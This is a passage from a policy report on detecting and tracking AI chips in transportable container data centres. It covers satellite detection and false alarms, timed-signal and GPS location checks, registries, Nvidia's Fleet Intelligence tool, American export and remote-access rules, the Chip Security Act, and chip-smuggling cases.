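Both values of *p* are only illustrations, and the real value for a container could be lower still. But the table shows that observers have plenty of time to find a commercial unit that stays in place for years, unless it is almost impossible to recognise. A state that moved its unit after every three weeks of work would usually escape inspection at any one site, but it would lose 40 per cent of the unit's working time even if each move took only two weeks.

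Moving a unit also does little to hide it in the long run. If an owner keeps it for seven weeks at each of four sites, observers have a separate 83 per cent chance of finding it at each site, so they would almost certainly find it at least once. Each move brings cranes and heavy lorries, which are easier to notice than a stationary unit. Inspectors who arrived after the unit had left would still find a concrete pad with thick power cables and cooling pipes. They could ask what the pad was for and keep watching it in case the owner came back.

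The formula assumes that each new image gives an independent chance of detection. This is reasonable if observers missed the unit because of cloud, shadow or a bad angle, which change from day to day, but wrong if the unit has no visible signature. If a container is inside an existing warehouse and its cooling equipment looks like the warehouse's own, *p* is zero for any number of images.

A mixture of the two cases can be misleading. Suppose that 30 per cent of units stand outdoors, where every image shows them, and the other 70 per cent are inside buildings, where no image does. A single round of images finds 30 per cent of the units, which looks like *p* = 0.3. The formula then predicts that 18 rounds will find nearly all the units, but every round will find the same 30 per cent. To find the rest, observers would need another kind of evidence, such as electricity records or an electrician's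 account.

### False alarms

A search that covers many ordinary sites will wrongly flag some of them. Suppose an authority checks 30,000 sites, the upper end of Pilz and Heim's estimate for data centres above 100 kilowatts. Suppose also that ten of them are hidden AI sites, and that the authority's method finds seven of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The authority then has to investigate about 300 false alarms along with the seven hidden sites, so only about one in 44 flagged sites is a hidden AI site.

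Three hundred visits might be manageable within one country but would be very difficult between rival states, because each demand for access would reduce goodwill and almost all of the demands would turn out to be mistaken. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts doesn't change this, because it measures only how many data centres the program recognised, not how many other buildings it wrongly flagged.

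Repeated images also produce more false alarms. If the errors were independent, three rounds of images over 30 days would flag about 890 innocent sites at least once. The authority could cut that to about nine by requiring two alerts at the same site before it acted. But the chance of detection would then fall from 66 to 22 per cent for a unit with *p* = 0.3 that stayed for 30 days. For a unit that stayed for 180 days, it would still be about 99 per cent.

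A different kind of evidence can help more than another image. If electricity records also had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and their errors were unrelated to those in the images, checking them would leave only three of the 300 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten assume this independence, which seems too optimistic for small sites. A refrigerated warehouse has both large chillers and a steady demand for power, so it could easily cause false alarms in both. Customs records or witnesses would be a better second test, because their errors have little to do with cooling.

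### How much hardware researchers have located

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about three million. The percentage comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered only 13 large American sites. These sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered by then, so the figure was a share of computing capacity, not of chips.

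It is also out of date. By September 2026 Epoch AI had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, and its latest estimate is 46 per cent. Some of the increase came from new data centres, but much of it came from researchers looking in more places and finding hardware that already existed in 2025 but that nobody had looked for.

Researchers know more about who owns the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies, using manufacturers' accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

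Most of those other owners are probably not hiding. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for their own use. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of publicly known, active data centres. Chips may also spend weeks or months in transit or storage before anyone installs them. Epoch AI has mostly looked for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so a small or old site can be missing from its list even if the owner did nothing to hide it.

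Many data centres can go unlocated without being hidden, as in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's list were Chinese, because researchers can verify so little there from public sources. Yet Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute with government ties that counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. China was publicising these projects, but announcements don't give outsiders the details they need to confirm a site.

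Smuggled chips are a better reason to worry, since their owners have something to hide. Epoch AI excludes these chips from its figure for Chinese buyers, but it cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. The estimate has a wide margin of error. At 576 chips per container, 100,000 chips would fill more than 170 containers.

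Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million chips with more work, which would leave about a million untraced. They use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is reassuring about a secret campus several times the size of Colossus 2, but a million chips would fill about 1,700 containers, so ownership records can't rule out a few dozen hidden containers.

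### Deliberate concealment

The size limits above apply to sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. If an owner is trying to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think observers can fully rule out even one of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing it would be difficult. States are best placed to hide a site, because they control the airspace, the permits and often the electricity company, and can order their employees to keep quiet.

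Hiding one sign of a data centre usually creates or strengthens another. An owner with a private generator stays out of the grid's records but needs regular fuel deliveries. Building underground hides the cooling equipment but requires moving a lot of earth. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellites could probably follow the construction of a large underwater data centre but would struggle to find it once it was finished. The same study rates an ordinary industrial building as the easiest hiding place, because deliveries and staff there attract no attention.

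A state that wants to hide AI chips therefore has little need for movable containers, because it could install ordinary racks in an ordinary building. Containers would help it set up quickly or leave a site that had come under suspicion, but they would also bring cranes, lorries and outdoor equipment that observers might notice.

Outside observers have few good ways to find a small installation in an existing building. They would need to know that the chips existed and that no declared site could account for them. If an authority recorded every new chip from the factory onwards, it would have to search only for chips sold before the records began.

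## Checking where the chips are

An authority can still track AI chips after their container moves, because each chip keeps the same identity. Scher and Thiergart divide this work into two steps. The authority first establishes where the chips are, through owners' declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them. It then keeps checking that they are still there, using timed network signals, satellite positioning, physical inventory or a registry.

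### Timed network signals

This method uses landmarks, which are trusted servers at known addresses. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by a company that sells location technology and an advocacy group, describes the main parts. In outline, a check has three steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number over the network.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back.
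3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

The signature proves which chip replied, and the time limits how far away it can be. If the chip is at distance *d*, the signal travels 2*d* in the round-trip time *t*. It can't travel faster than the signal speed *v*, so 2*d* is at most *v* × *t*, and therefore:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables follow indirect routes, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

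Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Over a satellite link, a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could have come from up to 4,500 kilometres away, so the authority couldn't use a landmark in London to rule out Tehran. The signal spends part of that time travelling up to the satellite and back down, but the authority can subtract this only if it knows the route. An owner could also use radio for part of a route on land, so a cautious authority would assume the higher speed everywhere, which turns the 500 kilometres into 750.

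When several landmarks are used, the chip must be inside all of their circles, which narrows the area. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A round trip over 32 kilometres of fibre takes only a third of a millisecond.

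An authority needs to locate chips more accurately when they are near the border of a country it wants to rule out. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip's reply to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds easily rules out China. The same reply time to a landmark in Hanoi doesn't rule out China, because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres away.

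The method can prove that a chip is within a circle around a landmark, but it can't detect a move inside that circle. It also can't prove that a chip is far away, because a slow reply could come from a nearby chip on a congested network. It fails completely if someone extracts the chip's private key, since a computer beside the landmark could then reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem.

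*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that timed signals were the most promising approach to checking where chips are. It estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Chips can also check each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly contact their neighbours, which reveals when one goes missing. This would reveal the theft of a few servers from a data centre, but not the removal of a whole container, because the neighbours would all move together.

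### Satellite positioning

A GPS receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position to within a few metres. This is precise enough to reveal a move to the next street.

A GPS receiver proves only where its antenna is. GPS signals are too weak to pass through a steel container, so the antenna has to be outside, and an owner could move the chips and leave the antenna at the declared site. Someone with a small transmitter can also imitate the civilian signals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory tracking, warns that any location a device reports about itself is easy to fake.

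### Inventory, seals and cameras

Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately because it needs no new technology. A small team could probably check all 72 servers in a pod in a day.

An inventory proves where particular chips were on the day it was taken. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a door or a server since the last inspection, and a camera may show who did it. Neither helps much if the owner can remove the chips and the inspectors don't return for a year.

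That danger is real if a report by the technology news site The Information, cited by GeoComply, is right. According to the report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained banned Nvidia chips from data centres in other countries, where the chips passed inspection before someone dismantled them and shipped them to China.

Video tours cost less than in-person visits, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner can stage them or generate the footage with AI. The paper suggests using timed signals for routine checks, and sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong.

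### A registry

A registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and declared location, and records every sale or move. This chain of custody shows who last had a missing chip and therefore has to explain its absence. The registry can't prove where a chip is, because it depends on people reporting accurately.

Smugglers exploit this by using buyers who look respectable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found chips reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in South-East Asia. In these cases, a registry would have recorded the first buyer correctly but missed where the chips went next.

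A registry is most useful when chips are switched off. Timed signals reveal little during shipping and storage, but a registry can include a deadline for chips to come online. If they don't, the authority can ask the registered owner to produce them.

### Four containers

Suppose an authority expects a signed reply from every unit each day and investigates after seven days of silence. The table shows how the methods would deal with four units. A false alarm is an alarm about a lawful unit, and a late alarm is one that comes after an unlawful move.

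| Unit | Timed signals | Satellite positioning | Inventory, seals and cameras | Registry alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in place | False alarm after a long network fault | False alarm if signals fail | False alarm if a repair breaks a seal | None |
| Moves lawfully within a country | False alarm unless the owner gives notice | False alarm unless the owner gives notice | False alarm if inspectors find an empty pad | None |
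| Moves unlawfully across a border | Late alarm, or none if the border is inside the circle | Prompt alarm, unless the owner fakes the position | Late alarm, at the next visit | None |
| Air-gapped military unit | Permanent false alarm, or none if exempt | None, unless the army lets it transmit | Late alarm, if inspectors may enter | None |

For a unit that stays in place, the number of false alarms depends mostly on how long the authority waits before investigating a lost connection. If each of 1,000 units lost its connection for more than a day twice a year, an authority that waited one day would have 2,000 cases to investigate each year. If only one in twenty of these outages lasted a week, waiting seven days would reduce that to 100, but it would also give a smuggler seven days before an investigation began.

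A lawful move within a country takes at least two weeks, so the unit would trigger an alarm halfway through unless its owner had told the registry. Once it restarted, the timed signals might look the same as before. For example, a unit could move between Chesterfield and Bristol, where two of the British sites described earlier stand, without leaving the 500-kilometre circle around a London landmark.

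An owner who wanted to take a unit abroad could exploit the same rule by giving notice of a domestic move, and would then have two weeks to drive the container across a border before anyone expected a reply. Even without notice, a lorry that left on the third day of silence and covered 800 kilometres a day could be about 4,000 kilometres away when the alarm came, and the alarm would not show where the unit had gone.

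Moving a container out of a small country might not trigger an alarm. Luxembourg City is less than 20 kilometres from France, so even at CSET's best accuracy, timed signals couldn't show that a container had crossed the border.

An air-gapped unit never replies to location checks. Treating its silence as suspicious would trigger a permanent alarm, but if the authority exempts the unit, nobody will notice when it leaves. A radio link used only for these checks would still break the air gap and could reveal the unit's position to an enemy. The remaining option is physical inspection, which depends on the army's consent.

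### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had shown it privately, and installing it would be optional for customers. That month Nvidia also announced an optional service, later named Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large groups of GPUs.

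The customer installs a program called an agent on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads power use, temperature, utilisation, errors, and the state of the network and software, and sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change any settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can check what it collects.

The service also checks, every day or on request, that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The GPU signs a set of measurements with a key stored on the chip, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. Nvidia offers this check, called attestation, only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The B300s in the Duos and Carbon3.ai pods are Blackwell chips, so they qualify. The service can monitor the health of the older H100s, but they can't provide the signed measurements.

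Attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. In its description, Nvidia says customers can sort their chips by location but doesn't describe any test of that location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays, which would make it a form of the timed-signal method.

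On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half of one per cent of the leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, a total that includes other makers' chips.

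The results are for audits by the US Department of Commerce. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. No one outside Nvidia has checked the figure of 100,000 either.

The requirement would probably apply to a company like Fossefall if it rented out the chips in its Leviathans, but it wouldn't apply to an army or a firm that used its own container for its own work. An air-gapped unit couldn't use the current version of Fleet Intelligence, because the agent has to send its data to Nvidia.

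### Would mandatory checks work?

The American chip industry and some members of Congress disagree about whether the government should require location checks, as the proposed Chip Security Act would. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the checks were feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

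Other evidence supports Foster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop". Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips, though Google didn't comment.

But Google's example is weak evidence about smugglers, since Google has no reason to deceive itself. A smuggler has physical possession of the chip and time to work on it, and a state also has laboratories that could try to extract the key. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around security features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the systems. The software seems feasible and could catch a dealer who reships chips from Malaysia to China, but the industry is right that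 it is untested against an owner with a state's resources.

The industry wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any law, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Supporters consider the call for more study a delaying tactic. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also begin by assessing possible mechanisms and their costs.

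Nvidia has also questioned whether chip diversion is a big enough problem to justify the effort. In October 2026 it called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

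### Would they make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a compulsory tracking feature would give attackers a new way into every chip that has it, including those in American military systems. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while still letting the government listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the system for government access the following year, and the chip was never widely used.

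Supporters of location checks reply that modern GPUs already have attestation, so a software update could add the checks without new hardware. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder. The comparison with Clipper is weak for timed signals, which need a signature and a clock but no access to the owner's data. It is stronger for the records that the checks produce, because a list of where every advanced chip is would help an enemy choose targets, as the attacks on the Gulf data centres showed. Storing only the country or region would reduce the danger but make it harder to notice a container moving between cities.

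Critics also fear that location checks will lead to a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. The present checks can't disable anything, but the fear has some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points to a passage in the Senate bill that would have officials study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Infobae reports that the bill would only let officials locate chips, but Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before connecting.

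Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned the company about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies. A state that buys its own containers to be independent seems especially likely to object to a chip that regularly contacts servers chosen by the United States.

### Trackers and seals on the container

The container itself could carry the seals and trackers that freight companies already use. The seals are numbered bolts that someone has to cut to open the doors. The trackers run on batteries and send a GPS position over a mobile or satellite network. A tracker costs very little compared with the chips in a pod.

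A tracker would help most while the chips were switched off and could not reply to timed signals, because it could still transmit from the lorry, the port and the warehouse. It would reveal a move from Chesterfield to Bristol, or from Luxembourg into France, within hours. If the owner gave notice of a domestic move, the authority could compare the container's route with the declared one and react to any deviation before the container reached the border.

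A tracker on a container shows only where the container is. The racks may travel separately for insurance reasons, and an owner could remove them later and leave the tracker on an empty container. Each crate of racks would therefore need its own seal and tracker during shipping, and inspectors would have to match the serial numbers on arrival.

After installation, a small secure computer in the container could link the tracker to the chips. Each day it would collect a signed reply from every chip and send the authority the list with the GPS position. If someone removed a server, its eight chips would disappear from the list. The computer would also have to time the replies, because otherwise the owner could move the chips elsewhere and connect them to the computer by fibre. A limit of a tenth of a millisecond would keep the chips within 10 kilometres of the computer, if they could reply that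 fast.

Timing the tracker's replies to outside signals would make its location harder to fake. An owner could still fake the GPS position, but only to a place consistent with the reply times, so a container in China couldn't be passed off as one in Singapore.

Door seals are less useful once the unit is running, because technicians will open the doors for repairs so often that a broken seal won't suggest tampering. Sealing each server would work better, since technicians would break only the seals on the machines they repaired and could record the replacements.

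An army would probably refuse to carry a transmitter, but it might accept a sealed recorder with a GPS receiver, which gives off no deliberate signal. The recorder could store its positions until an inspector came to read them, so any alarm would come late. A full record would also reveal the army's movements, but the recorder could instead store only whether the data centre had left the country.

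## Laws that depend on where the hardware is

The laws that apply to a container of AI chips can change when it is moved, or when it stays in place but gets a new customer. American export law applies to the chips anywhere in the world. Permits for land and generators apply to a single site, and the European Union's AI Act applies to whoever develops a model, wherever the chips are.

### How export law follows a chip

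The American export rules, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, cover advanced AI chips made in Taiwan because the factories there use American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip stays under the rules after someone builds it into a foreign-made server or other item. The rules therefore cover the chips in the modules that Armada is building for Fossefall in Dublin.

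The outcome of a move depends on a few legal terms:

- An export is a shipment from the United States to another country.
- A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.
- The end user is the person or company abroad that receives the goods and ultimately uses them.
- The approved destination is the place where the authorities have allowed the goods to go, normally the one named in the licence.

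An owner who sells a container to a neighbour makes an in-country transfer, even if the container never leaves its concrete pad. Hauling it to another town in the same country isn't a transfer if the owner keeps using it for the same work.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends partly on the destination country. Before November 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS normally refuses licences for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and normally approves them for countries such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Vietnam. All six are on the list of covered countries in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

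The requirement also depends on the company. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or in Macau needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rules by buying a container through a subsidiary in Norway.

In November BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries, because it considers smuggling from them especially likely. The addition doesn't apply to users with an American parent company if the supplier files monthly reports. These reports list the parties to each transaction, the destination, and the type and number of chips. If an American company later moved its own container across Malaysia, no new report would apparently be needed, because there would be no new transaction.

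### One container, three moves

Suppose a Norwegian company with no restricted parent buys a container with 576 Nvidia B300 chips and installs it near Oslo. The company doesn't need an American licence, because Norway isn't on the list.

The company first moves the container to Bergen. The container hasn't crossed a border, and its end user and end use are the same, so the move needs no licence. If the company had needed a licence to import the chips, BIS could have required them to stay at one site, and the move might have broken that condition.

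Next, the company takes the container abroad, which is a re-export. A move to Sweden needs no licence, a move to Malaysia has needed one since November, and BIS would almost certainly refuse one for China. The company is responsible for getting the licence even though neither it nor the container is in the United States.

Finally, the company leaves the container where it is and finds a new customer. Selling the container to another Norwegian company that has no restricted parent is an in-country transfer, but it needs no licence. If the company instead keeps the container and rents all the chips to a Chinese company, it now needs a licence.

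The table compares this container with an identical one that the company already owns in Malaysia.

| What the owner does | Container in Norway | Container in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Moves it to another town | No licence | No licence, unless a condition ties it to one site |
| Takes it to the other country in this table | Licence | No licence |
| Sells it to an unrestricted local company | No licence | Licence |
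| Rents all its chips to a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

The container in Malaysia could be moved anywhere in the country without a new licence, but its owner would need one to sell it, even to the company next door. This issue arises more often with leased units. Each time a leasing company takes back an HPE Mod Pod and places it with another customer, the end user changes, even if the unit stays where it is.

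### A rule about who uses the computing

Chinese companies have used advanced chips without owning them by renting computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, while data centres there served customers in China. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

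The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its approach with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

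The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch calculated a similar figure of 750. A B300 has a TPP of 36,000 with either eight-bit or sixteen-bit numbers, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the chip's speed. About 333 B300s therefore reach the threshold, or fewer if BIS counts the chip's faster four-bit mode.

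One container with 576 chips can therefore exceed the limit. The limit is lower than those in most proposed international agreements. At 40 per cent utilisation, 333 B300s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

An owner can't avoid the limit just by spreading the chips over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centres as separate sites that a network connects into a single pooled resource. Containers that train one model together would surely count as linked, but containers that each run their own copy of a model to answer questions might not, unless a shared system divides the questions among them.

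An older rule covers some of these unlinked containers. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips "for an entity" with a restricted parent. BIS now interprets this to include any restricted company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. A small container used only by one Chinese company would therefore need a licence even below the 12 million threshold.

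A Chinese company could probably still stay below both limits by renting 280 chips in each of ten containers with separate owners and no links between them. This setup would work well for running models, though poorly for training them. Under the new rule, BIS also counts indirect access, for example through a foreign firm that trains models for a Chinese customer. If one firm arranged all ten rentals, BIS might argue that the sites were linked.

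The rule works only if suppliers find out who the customers are, so they must ask each foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) advises that a refusal to answer is a "red flag", which the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Suppliers must also warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) had already attached similar duties to chips that the United States allowed into China. Buyers of those chips must prevent unauthorised remote access.

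For containers, a rule based on who uses the chips remotely has a clear advantage over one based on location, because it still applies after the container moves. A Chinese customer counts the same whether the chips are in Oslo or Bergen. But suppliers may struggle to learn who uses a container that has changed hands several times. An air-gapped container has no remote users, so the rule doesn't apply to it, whatever its owner is running.

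Systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt if the supplier files a report. The exemption doesn't cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so a container that recommended videos and ran a chatbot, even at different times of day, would not be exempt.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and it wants companies that broke that rule to come forward. Congress may settle part of the question. The reporter Maggie Eastland says that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence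 bill, and that the act includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

Some host countries are adding their own rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use. The power figures would probably be more useful for tracking containers, because moving one between two Malaysian sites changes the power use at both but not the number of GPUs imported.

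### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden country. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that the Act had cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had made "minimal changes" but hadn't yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

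Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) set out a full version of the Act in June. It covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. Ordinary processors and network switches are exempt, and so is every chip inside the United States. A containerised data centre in the United States would therefore come under the Act only if it left the country.

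Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Any of the following could count:

1. Inspectors periodically visit the approved destination to audit or count the chips.
2. An American company, or another that the department considers reliable, periodically confirms that all the chips are there. An American company using this option must also control how they are operated, repaired and disposed of.
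3. A trusted server times the chip's replies to check its location.
4. The department accepts another method that gives "significant confidence" that the chips haven't gone to a forbidden country.

The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It wouldn't have to require a kill switch, hardware changes, or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. It could also waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness, but only after meeting several other conditions and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

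Huizenga's June amendment has weaker reporting rules than the version a House committee passed in March. The March text required Commerce to make companies report whenever a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when someone tampered with it. Under the amendment, the department "may" require these reports but does not have to. It may also keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, and demand the information it needs to do so.

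The amendment has no provisions specifically for hardware designed to move. This matters little for timed signals, which only have to show that a container isn't in a forbidden country. A company's own confirmation could also work well, since the company can keep control of a container while it travels. Periodic audits are a poor fit because they take place at the "approved destination", which the amendment doesn't define. If the term means an address, inspectors may find that the container has lawfully moved elsewhere, and if it means a country, they may not know where in that country to look.

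Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners who know when an audit will take place can remove anything incriminating beforehand, so she wants inspections at random or at very short notice. If the chips were in a transportable container, owners could also keep them elsewhere between audits and bring them back in time to be counted.

The Commerce Department could fix most of this when it writes the rules. It could require owners to give notice before each move, update the approved destination and accept an audit at the new site. The amendment seems to allow these requirements, but it would not oblige the department to impose them. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the department would have until about the end of 2027 to finish the rules. Rehman notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days.

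### What smugglers have actually moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Smuggling is hidden, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. That much computing power would fill about 500 pods of 576 B300s each, and is 60 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in South-East Asia. Supermicro itself was not a defendant. The prosecutors allege that members of the group deceived inspectors with dummy servers. If the allegations are true, an audit that only counts boxes can fail even when the boxes never leave the site, because some of them may be dummies.

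American officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, but by mid-November the Commerce Department hadn't done so. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules.

Suspicions like these can cover two acts. A company might ship the chips to China, or keep them in Singapore and rent them to Chinese customers. The difference matters for a mobile unit because a location check could expose a shipment but not a rental. The November rule deals with rentals, but it relies on companies to be truthful about their customers.

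No publicly known smuggling case appears to involve a complete transportable unit. Smugglers want chips, and a server is far easier to hide among ordinary freight than a 20-tonne container with its own cooling pipes. In the DeepSeek case, someone reportedly dismantled the hardware before shipping it.

A container might appeal more to an owner who already uses it lawfully near a border. A mining company, for example, could drive its unit to a site in a neighbouring country and restart it there without unpacking the servers. That would be an unlawful re-export if the company needed a licence and didn't have one. The company might do this by mistake, because a site manager could easily think of the move as relocating company equipment.

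BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter licensing. The threat gives a country like Malaysia a reason to watch its own borders, which American inspectors can't do for it. It would be less effective against a government that wanted the chips to get through.

### Temporary turbines in Memphis

Local regulators have already had to deal with mobile equipment at AI data centres, mainly generators. When xAI built Colossus in Memphis, it couldn't get enough power from the grid at first, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the site is close to several mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air quality.

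The argument was about how long a machine can stay and still count as temporary. Under American federal rules, a portable engine can count as "nonroad", like a bulldozer's, and avoid the permits that a power plant needs. It loses that status if it stays at one location for more than 12 consecutive months, and time spent there by a replacement engine that does the same job counts towards that limit. Local officials in Memphis held that xAI's turbines could operate for up to 364 days without a permit.

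The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents of the turbines, argued that turbines this large had never qualified for the exemption. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit to keep 15 of them. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued new standards for gas turbines and rejected the idea that portable or temporary turbines are exempt from air permits.

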